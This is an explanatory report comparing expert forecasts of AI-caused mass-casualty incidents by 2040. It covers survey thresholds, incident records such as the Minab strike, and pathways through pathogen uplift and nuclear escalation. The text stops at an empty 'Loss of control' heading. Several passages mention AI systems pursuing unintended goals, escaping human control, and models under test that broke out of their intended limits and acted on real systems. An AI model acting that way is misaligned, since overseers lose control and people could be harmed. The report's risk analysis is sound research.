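# Expert forecasts of AI-caused mass-casualty incidents by 2040: a million deaths or ten thousand

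## What counts as an AI-caused mass-casualty incident

Some experts think the worst incident an AI system causes before the end of 2040 could kill a million people. Others expect thousands of deaths at most.

An AI-caused mass-casualty incident is an event that kills many people and would not have happened, or not on that scale, without an AI system. Forecasters, researchers and lawmakers use some version of this definition, but they set different minimum death tolls and different tests for whether AI caused the deaths. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give very different probabilities, because one counts deaths that the other leaves out.

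### The scale of death tolls

The tolls under discussion differ so much in size that it is easiest to compare them by powers of ten.

| Deaths | A disaster of roughly that size |
|---|---|
| 50 | London transport bombings, July 2005 (52 victims) |
| 1,000 | Collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory, Bangladesh, 2013 (about 1,100) |
| 10,000 | Earthquake and tsunami in Japan, March 2011 (about 18,500 dead or missing) |
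| 1 million | Great Famine in Ireland, 1845–1852 (about 1 million) |
| 10% of humanity (now some 830 million) | Perhaps the Black Death of the 14th century; estimates vary widely |
| Extinction | None |

Cold War strategists measured the toll of nuclear war in megadeaths, each equal to a million deaths. One megadeath is 100 times the toll of an incident that kills 10,000 people, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cause about 830 megadeaths.

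Lawmakers have set thresholds far below ten thousand deaths. California's law on advanced AI models, whose text appears in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in property damage. New York's RAISE Act first set its threshold at 100 people and later lowered it to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so an incident could meet either threshold without killing anyone.

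Surveys cover much higher death tolls, but with wide gaps between thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 wave, which included questions about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and about a global catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die within it. Both ten thousand and a million deaths fall between those two thresholds.

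*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale. It reports a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. "Substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than a million. "Severe" therefore covers most of the range in dispute, including both an incident with 200 deaths and one with 900,000.

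Some definitions also count financial damage. LEAP's threshold is either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the Delphi study's is either a million deaths or the same sum. A question on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money, values each death at $10 million, which would make $100 billion equal to 10,000 deaths. A high probability of "catastrophic" harm may therefore be mostly a forecast of financial loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

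### Three routes from an AI system to a death

An AI system's own actions can kill people, as when a program running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve. A person can also use a system to kill, for example by getting its help with a pathogen. Or people can come to depend on a system, so that its failure kills more of them than it would have before they depended on it.

Few official categories match these distinctions exactly. California's law lists expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon separately from cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Neither clause covers a hospital that can't treat patients because its software has failed. The Delphi study has one category for people who deliberately use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities, which can cause harm through misuse, accident, or a system pursuing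 goals its makers did not intend. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so adding the two probabilities would count some deaths twice.

Forecasting questions differ even more. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the criteria used in questions on Manifold and on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Two Metaculus questions require the AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters that a human ordered or that resulted from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. A Manifold question about a million deaths or $100 billion in damage counts disasters caused by misuse of AI or its use in war. A Metaculus question about the near-extinction of humanity applies a "but for" test: the event must have been impossible or extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI in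 the year before it.

An invented case makes the difference concrete. An ice storm cuts power to a northern city in January. An AI system runs the grid, and 2,000 people die before the power returns:

- 400 would have died in the storm whoever ran the grid.
- 300 die on the first night, because the system misreads its sensors and disconnects two hospitals and the streets around them.
- 500 die because extortionists use a commercial AI model to write malware that delays the restart by a day.
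- 800 die because the utility, trusting the system, had dismissed the engineers who could restore power by hand.

AI killed 300 people if only malfunctions count, or 800 if misuse counts too. Under the "but for" test, which adds the deaths from dependence, the total is 1,600. Counting every death in an event that involved AI brings it to 2,000. Under the narrow Metaculus rule, the total could be zero if the utility had neglected to monitor the system. A forecaster asked whether AI had caused an incident with a thousand deaths would have to answer yes under some of these rules and no under others.

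The "but for" test is the closest to the ordinary meaning of "caused", and it is the only one of the narrower rules that covers deaths resulting from dependence on AI. Its weakness is that it requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the AI system, which nobody can observe. This estimate is difficult to make for a power cut, and for a war or an epidemic it may stay in dispute for decades.

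Whether an incident counts also depends on which software is considered AI. A flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down in two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. It followed fixed rules, and most people would call it ordinary automation. The Manifold question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* excludes traditional software bugs and simple machine-learning tools such as text recognition.

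### Irresponsible deployment

Irresponsible deployment means releasing or using an AI system without the testing, safeguards or oversight its risks call for. The utility in the example did this when it dismissed its engineers before anyone checked whether the city could manage without them. A developer does it by releasing a model that can help design a pathogen without first testing for that ability.

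Two of the 24 risks in the Delphi study are relevant here. One is competition between developers or states, which can lead them to release unsafe and error-prone systems to stay ahead. The other is overreliance, which MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as people trusting a system in critical situations where their trust can cause harm.

The death toll alone does not show whether an AI system was deployed irresponsibly. That depends on the choices people made, since a well-tested system may still kill people and a reckless release may happen to harm nobody. The narrowest forecasting questions exclude deaths involving human negligence, which rules out many of the deaths that irresponsible deployment would cause. A low forecast on such a question is therefore not evidence that careless use is safe.

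### One incident or many

California's law counts only harm "arising from a single incident", and the Manifold question on $1 billion in losses also excludes cumulative damage. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* counts cumulative deaths, such as those across a fleet of self-driving cars, as long as an official report or a major news organisation names AI as the primary cause.

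The dispute over a million deaths or ten thousand concerns single incidents, in which the deaths share one origin. The deaths can be spread over time, so an epidemic that starts from one release of a pathogen is a single incident even if it lasts two years. A cumulative count would give very different results because it would add up deaths from separate events. Road crashes, for example, kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. If self-driving cars replaced every human driver and cut that number by 90%, about 120,000 people a year would still die in crashes with an AI system driving. The cumulative count would pass a million deaths within nine years, even though the same cars would have saved more than nine million lives in that time.

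Some harm fits neither description well. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as an open takeover by an uncontrollable system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken economies and political institutions until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. An incident count would include only the trigger, even though most of the causes came earlier.

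How hard an incident is to stop also matters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade losses of control over AI by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how difficult it is to interrupt). Their "bounded" category covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty, and their "strict" category covers outcomes as permanent as human extinction. An incident that killed a million people would count as bounded if people eventually stopped it.

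### How to read the probabilities

The probability of an event by a given date is the chance that it happens at any time up to that date. This probability cannot fall as the date moves later, so a consistent forecaster's figure for 2040 lies between their figures for 2030 and 2050.

In a comment published by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one member put the chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years at about 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI, if superintelligence arrived, at about 70%. The 70% is a conditional probability, meaning it applies only if superintelligence arrives, so quoting it alone would overstate the forecast. Multiplying the two figures gives a 28% chance of both. The forecaster's overall figure would also include the chance of a million deaths from AI without superintelligence.

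The median is the middle answer when answers are ranked, and the mean is the average. Samotsvety's six estimates for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Their median is 13% and their mean is about 17%, because the two highest answers raise the mean. Samotsvety published 9.7%, a geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the answers together and gives more weight to the low ones. LEAP's headline figures are medians and the Delphi study's are means, so they are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues say that their means summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

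An exceedance probability is the chance that a death toll reaches or passes a given number. When *Probability of AI-caused disaster* appeared, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance of an AI malfunction before 2032 with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 25% chance of one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The 55-point difference is the chance that the worst malfunction reaches the first level but not the second. Exceedance probabilities cannot rise with the toll, because any incident that kills 10,000 people has also killed 1,000. Manifold's users broke this rule by giving a 56% chance to an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and 55% to one with at least 1,000. Fewer than 15 people had bet on either question, which is a reason to give such figures little weight.

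### Deaths on record

Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database, a public index of harms and near harms from AI systems in use, had passed 1,800 by November 2026. Most of the fatal cases added between May and July involve one person or a few people. They include suicides, a Texas crash in which the driver said driver assistance was on, and a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT allegedly helped plan.

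One entry from the same months records far more deaths. On 28 February 2026, American forces struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 150 civilians, many of them children, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492*. The military was using Maven, a Palantir system that reportedly included Anthropic's Claude model, to choose targets in that campaign. OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, blames the AI system outright and puts the toll at 165 to 180.

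Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* judges that Claude was unlikely to be the primary cause and that human error was the key factor. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the investigation found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the site and that its computer systems did not exchange information. On that evidence, the Minab strike does not count as an AI malfunction. The "but for" test is harder to apply, because Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day and it is unclear whether officers working at a slower pace would have caught the mistake.

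The database lists Google's Android earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, and a few seconds' warning might have saved some of them. But without the system there would have been no such warning at all, so under the "but for" test it caused none of the deaths unless people had relied on it instead of some other protection.

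The number of entries in the database is a poor guide to how often AI kills people. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that clusters of entries partly reflect what the editors chose to research. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which sorts 1,600 of the incidents by type and severity, notes that voluntary reporting biases the sample. These gaps probably hide small incidents more than large ones. An AI system that had plainly killed a thousand people at once would be hard to miss, and no such case is known.

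## What surveyed experts estimated

No one appears to have surveyed experts on how likely AI is to kill a given number of people by 2040. The closest source is Imagining the Digital Future's *Briefer responses tied to the primary research question*, a collection of expert comments on life in 2040. Some discuss AI as a threat to humanity's existence, but the organisers had asked only a general question about change. LEAP's questions about deaths used other dates, though its wave of May and June 2026 included a question about authoritarian government by 2040. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by then if AI progress is rapid.

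Any estimate for 2040 therefore has to be inferred from forecasts with earlier or later deadlines. Since late 2024, four groups have published usable forecasts, for death tolls ranging from 50 people to a tenth of humanity.

### Fifty deaths by 2050

Of these surveys, LEAP used the lowest death threshold. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 35% among the public and 70% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

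Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts for extreme outcomes, as they did in a 2022 tournament on existential risks, but here they gave the higher figure. One plausible reason is that 50 deaths is not an extreme outcome. A single airliner crash or hospital fire can kill that many, and a forecaster can expect AI to cause something similar within 24 years without believing in superintelligence.

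The alternative threshold of $100 billion probably adds little to the 62%. At Manifold's rate of $10 million per death, it is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, 200 times LEAP's death threshold. One event would have to cost nearly five times as much as all the cybercrime losses the FBI reported for 2025, about $21 billion. LEAP's figure is therefore mainly a forecast of deaths, but with a threshold far below ten thousand.

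Respondents most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Infrastructure errors and transport accidents can happen without an attacker if a system is deployed before it is reliable enough, so a good part of the 62% seems to concern irresponsible deployment.

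The prominence of military systems creates a difficulty, because a strike like the one on the school in Minab, which came less than three months before the survey opened, would count only if a judge decided that AI had caused it.

LEAP's organisers also asked when the event would happen, assuming it happened by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, placing half of the risk in the first decade of a period of more than 24 years.

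### A million deaths in one year

Samotsvety's is the only one of the four forecasts that uses a threshold of a million deaths with no monetary alternative. In October 2024 the group estimated the chance that each of 16 hazards would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the following decade. Six members gave estimates for AI, ranging from 1% to 40%, which Samotsvety combined into 9.7%.

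AI ranked fifth, behind war (23%), natural pandemics (22%), hazards that nobody had thought to list (21%) and a third world war (12%). Climate change (2.5%) and volcanoes (1%) were far below it. Four of the six respondents put the risk from AI at 10% or higher, and two of them considered it more likely than a natural pandemic that kills a million people in a year.

The hazards overlap because Samotsvety counted an event under every heading that fitted it. If an army used an AI-invented biological weapon in a third world war, the event would count three times. Members interpreted this rule differently. One assumed that wars fought with AI counted towards the AI figure, while another was unsure whether to include wars that AI had caused. Because war was the most likely hazard on the list, that uncertainty could explain much of the gap between 1% and 40%.

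Samotsvety's estimate for biological weapons of every kind, with or without AI, was 2.2%. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen would count toward both this figure and the 9.7% for AI, so such attacks can account for at most about 2 of the 9.7 percentage points. The rest would have to come from other causes, such as war or systems that escape human control. This breakdown is rough, because only three members gave a figure for biological weapons and they may not have been thinking of AI when they did.

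Samotsvety's question required the deaths to fall within one year, which makes it a little stricter than the definition of a single incident. An epidemic that killed 600,000 people in each of two years would be one incident with 1.2 million deaths, but it would not have counted.

The aggregate of 9.7% comes from only six practised forecasters, who were not certain of their own numbers. One wrote of wavering between 0.2% and 20%. The aggregate is best read as a sign that they took the possibility of a million deaths seriously in 2024, and the exact figure deserves little weight.

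### A million deaths or comparable harm by 2030

The Delphi study used the same toll with a much shorter deadline and produced much higher estimates. Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive publications on AI risk and governance. They gave their first answers in September 2025 and could revise them in two further rounds, in October and November. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

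Experts chose which risks to rate based on what they knew about, with 120 claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and only 34 in environmental harm. For each risk they chose, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The catastrophic level covered ten kinds of harm, so a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, the worldwide collapse of democracy, or a total surveillance state would each qualify.

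The experts estimated the probability of each risk causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments add no further measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Under business as usual, the mean estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

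| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones | about 17% | | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

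The drop from 18 risks to five is less dramatic than it sounds, because it depends on where the threshold is set. False information had an estimate of 12.8% under business as usual, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, so it could easily have fallen on the other side. The changes in probability are more informative. For the five risks in the table, mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by about two-fifths to three-fifths. The largest proportional fall was for competition between developers or states, the risk most directly tied to irresponsible deployment.

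This contrast is the closest any of the surveys comes to measuring how much risk irresponsible deployment adds. By the experts' estimates, ordinary care would prevent about half of the risk. That figure could be too low, because business as usual already includes today's safeguards, and a world without them would presumably be worse. It could also be too high. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a strict licensing law and another a voluntary code. They also point out that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall.

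Several experts explained why so much risk would remain. One wrote that dangerous capabilities can emerge as developers build larger systems, which makes them hard to predict and control. Others cited race pressures and the advantage of being first. Experts disagreed about the risk from AI systems with goals of their own. One complained that the field had no unified theory of how such goals arise, while others thought the risk was implausible with current designs.

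Nobody in the study estimated how likely business as usual was to continue, but LEAP has some evidence on this. Its median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Those who expected early action pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026. Sceptics replied that voluntary restraint by companies would take the place of state action, and that governments tend to regulate how people use a product after its release. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as restricting a first release, because the models were already public.

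The Delphi figures are much weaker as forecasts of deaths than they look. At $10 million per death, a million deaths would equal 100 times the financial threshold, so an expert could put 20 points on "catastrophic" for cyberattacks while expecting them to kill very few people. The results for the milder risks suggest that many experts did think this way. Even with mitigations, all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups than for others. It is hard to see how either of these could kill a million people by 2030.

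A mean also doesn't show how widely experts disagree. If nine experts give catastrophe a 5% chance and a tenth gives it 60%, the mean is 10.5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their panel disagreed most about catastrophe, the top level of harm. The experts typically expected "substantial" harm, the level with fewer than 100 casualties.

The 24 figures also can't be combined into one, because the categories overlap. If the risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, even with mitigations. With overlapping categories, this calculation would count the same disasters many times. The study did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe. To be consistent with the individual figures, that chance under business as usual must be at least 21.5%, the highest single figure.

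The experts' worries did not always match their estimates. When each chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth by severity. Many experts evidently consider this a serious problem but don't expect it to cause the largest disasters.

### Ten million deaths by 2050

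National security professionals gave lower estimates, but for a higher death toll. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them in the United States between 30 April and 15 July 2026. About 87% had worked in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years, and the group included former under secretaries and retired generals. Two of the paper's four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped develop the questions.

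The survey asked respondents to choose a probability range for AI causing a catastrophe that killed more than 10 million people before 2050. About 26% of them gave at least a 10% chance, and most of the others chose 1% to under 5%. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% gave at least 5%, so the median answer was between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction through AI within 50 years below 1%.

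Respondents thought AI was much more likely to escape human control than to cause ten million deaths. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. The press release describes this as 33% of respondents expecting a loss of control, which is a different claim. The median for a ten-million-death catastrophe was below 5%. Even if every such catastrophe began with a loss of control, these medians would imply that fewer than one loss of control in six leads to ten million deaths. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different respondents, but it suggests that the group expected most losses of control to be containable, or at least to cause far fewer than ten million deaths.

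The experts ranked deliberate misuse by an adversary, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber weapons, as the greatest threat, and 72% placed it among their top three. Specialists answered further questions in their own fields. Of the 25 who answered those on chemical and biological weapons, 52% thought AI favoured the attacker and 12% the defender. Those who answered the nuclear questions feared that a false warning or misreading by an AI system during a crisis could lead to an unplanned nuclear launch. The group's median was low even though its members had considered events that could kill ten million people, either through an engineered epidemic or a nuclear exchange.

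Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked what chance of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more and 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit. In the survey's best-known result, 61% of the 56 people who gave definite answers for both their forecast and their limit put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 people, fewer than a third of everyone surveyed.

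The sample was not representative. The organisers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest colleagues, which they acknowledge probably attracted people who already saw AI as an important policy issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Both the recruitment method and this support would tend to push the estimates up, yet the median was still under 5%.

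Timing may have had the opposite effect. The survey closed on 15 July. Over the next three weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which models under test had broken out of their intended limits and acted against real computer systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said she was sure these incidents would have influenced the results. LEAP closed five weeks before the survey, so its answers don't reflect them either.

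### A tenth of humanity

LEAP's second question about deaths used the highest death threshold short of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe, one that would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million people, within five years. Respondents answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

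The median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The estimates for rapid progress are five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

Each of these figures assumes a particular scenario, so none is the panel's overall forecast. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would estimate 3% by 2050. The choice of scenario affects the estimate more than most other considerations could. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a reader who is confident that AI will reach the rapid scenario.

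In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protective rules. This is a reason to doubt the very largest death tolls, but it depends on AI causing serious incidents along the way, and it gives little basis for estimating whether the first would kill a thousand people or a million.

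The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in war, disease and everything else that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the older dangers were substantial even without AI. Part of this disagreement is again about attribution, because forecasters might differ on whether to count a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe if both sides used AI to select targets.

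For 2050, the national security professionals and LEAP's experts gave similar probabilities for very different death tolls. The security professionals' median was between 1% and 5% for 10 million deaths, and the LEAP experts' medians were 1% and 5% for about 800 million. The two groups probably disagree about the risk, and LEAP's experts would probably have given a higher figure for 10 million deaths if asked. A person who held both views would have to believe that almost any AI catastrophe that killed 10 million people would go on to kill hundreds of millions.

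### From the surveys to 2040

LEAP's timing question provides the firmest basis for a 2040 estimate. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would happen by 2050, and a 50% chance that, if it did, it would happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives a 31% chance by 2035, so the figure for 2040 lies between 31% and 62%. The same calculation for superforecasters gives a range of 35% to 70%.

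A narrower figure for 2040 depends on how the remaining half of the probability is distributed over the 15 years from 2036 to 2050. If it is spread evenly, a third of it falls by the end of 2040, which gives 41% for experts and 47% for superforecasters. But the forecasters put a quarter of the total into the four years between 2031 and 2035, so an even spread would make the pace drop abruptly after that. If the pace slows gradually instead, the 2040 figures rise to about 47% and 53%. All of these figures come from multiplying the median answer to one question by the median answer to another, as if one person had given both. They are accurate to within perhaps ten percentage points.

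The table lists the forecasts in order of death toll. All entries in the last column are inferred, because none of the panels gave a figure for 2040.

| Toll | Panel | Period | Estimate | Inferred for the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | by 2050 | 62% | 31–62% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | by 2050 | 70% | 35–70% |
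| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute, public | by 2050 | 35% | 35% or less |
| Over 1 million deaths in one year | Samotsvety, six forecasters | ten years from October 2024 | 9.7% | 9.7% or more |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable harm | Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | by 2030 | 21.5%; 12% with mitigations | at least these figures, mostly not for deaths |
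| Over 10 million deaths | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security professionals | before 2050 | median between 1% and 5% | under 5% |
| Over 10% of humanity, slow progress | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | by 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.08%, 1%, 2% | 0.08–1% |
| Over 10% of humanity, rapid progress | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | by 2030, 2050, 2100 | 1%, 5%, 10% | 1–5% |
| Extinction | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, security professionals | within 50 years | most below 1% | most below 1% |

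LEAP's questions about AI killing a tenth of humanity include the dates 2030 and 2050, but not 2040. If the yearly risk is constant between those dates, the experts' answers imply a risk of about 0.5% by 2040 with slow AI progress and about 3% with rapid progress.

Samotsvety's forecast has to be extended to reach 2040, which makes the result less reliable. A 9.7% chance over ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1%. At that rate, the chance of a year with a million deaths from AI between now and the end of 2040 is about 13%. The same method gives 1.4% to 51% for the individual forecasters. A constant rate also misrepresents what some of them believed. The member who gave a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years tied most of the danger to its arrival, so that person's yearly risk would rise sharply then.

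It would be a mistake to extend the Delphi study to 2040 by repeating its 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in each five-year period. The resulting 52% would reflect financial and political damage at least as much as deaths, and the calculation assumes that nobody would respond to the harm of the first five years.

None of the four groups asked about ten thousand deaths. Within LEAP, the chance of an incident of that size by 2040 can't be lower than the chance of a global catastrophe, or higher than the chance of an event that meets the lowest threshold. In a world of rapid progress, the median expert's answers put those limits at about 3% and between 40% and 50%. The same limits apply to a million deaths, so an expert could give LEAP's median answer to every question and still put the chance of a million deaths by 2040 at either 3% or 40%.

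## The case for a million deaths or more

People who think AI could well kill a million people in one incident argue mainly that a few kinds of harm keep growing by themselves once they have started, so the final toll depends very little on the size of the first failure. They don't necessarily expect more frequent AI failures than other people do.

### Harm that grows by itself

Unlike an explosion at a chemical plant, which kills only people within its reach, an infectious disease keeps spreading as long as each patient infects, on average, more than one other person. Epidemiologists call that average the reproduction number, R.

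If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Each initial case leads on average to 1/(1 − R) cases in total, so at R = 0.9 a release that infects 50 people ends after about 500 cases. If R is above 1, the outbreak can grow until immunity or people's precautions bring R back down. In the standard textbook model, where nobody takes precautions, an outbreak that takes hold infects about 80% of the population at R = 2 and about 18% at R = 1.1. Worldwide, 18% is more than a billion people, compared with about 500 in the example at R = 0.9.

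The size of the release matters much less. If R is 2 and 1% of infected people die, a million deaths requires 100 million infections. A single initial case leads to that many after 26 rounds of infection, and a hundred initial cases after 19.

Those who expect a million deaths see a similar pattern in nuclear retaliation, in an AI system that uses each gain in power to gain more, and in breakdowns that spread between interdependent services. Nobody can measure R for these, so the argument rests on accounts of how each disaster would unfold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks, including weapons of mass destruction and both sudden and gradual loss of control.

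*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain. Modest disagreements about the steps also produce large disagreements about the chain. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gives the full chain about a 33% chance, while someone who gives each step 50% gives the chain about 3%.

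### A released pathogen

This chain begins with uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The system helps somebody make a dangerous pathogen that they could not have made otherwise. That person releases it or lets it escape. The pathogen spreads with R above 1, kills a meaningful share of the people it infects, and moves too fast for vaccines, treatment and isolation to contain it.

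The first step assumes that a lack of knowledge holds would-be attackers back today more than a lack of practical skill, equipment or interest. The release requires either a person or group with both the ability and the intention, or a careless laboratory. The last step assumes that AI helps attackers more or sooner than it helps defenders, who can use the same tools to speed up work on vaccines.

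A 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, found that recent AI progress could transform the design of synthetic pathogens. RAND's researchers still envisioned people overseeing and carrying out any attack, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). One expert quoted by Saeri and colleagues imagined a scenario with no attacker, in which an AI system that controls laboratory experiments creates a virus while trying to solve a problem for its users, and the virus leaks.

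Developers can try to stop an attack at the start by refusing to help, but harmful requests can resemble useful ones. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked a request for help with a proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus progressively more harmful. Such research can also contribute to vaccines.

Sceptics object that instructions alone do not produce a pathogen, and that laboratory work takes practical skill which people acquire over years. The usual reply is that an AI system can also coach someone through failed attempts, and that if enough people try, one may succeed even though most fail. The step from advice to a working pathogen is the weakest part of the case, and researchers have begun to test it in trials. The later steps need no AI, as COVID-19 showed by killing at least seven million people by official counts.

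### Escalation to nuclear war

AI could contribute to a nuclear war without having any authority to launch weapons. Suppose a government uses AI to interpret warning data or advise its leaders. During a crisis, the system reports an attack that is not happening, or misclassifies an exercise as preparation for one. The leaders have only minutes to decide, and they launch. The other side retaliates, and the war escalates. A few warheads on large cities could kill a million people, not counting deaths from fallout or from a nuclear winter that ruins harvests.

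The first assumption is that governments will use AI in nuclear decisions. They have already used it in decisions about conventional war, as in the American campaign in Iran. The second is that the AI will make a serious error during a crisis, which is plausible because there have been few nuclear crises to train it on. Leaders would also have to act before anyone checked the warning by other means, and a first strike would have to lead to more strikes.

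RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if states built AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI system gained unauthorised access. Those who fear this pathway reply that the safeguards mainly guard against a machine launching by itself, and less against a person believing a false report.

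A false alarm in 1983 supports both sides, because a warning system failed badly and human judgement stopped the error from going further. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be wrong, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more. The weakest step in the argument is therefore the decision to launch without independent confirmation. AI would make that decision more likely if officers trusted it more than Petrov trusted his satellites, or if it gave them less time to doubt a warning.

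### Loss of control

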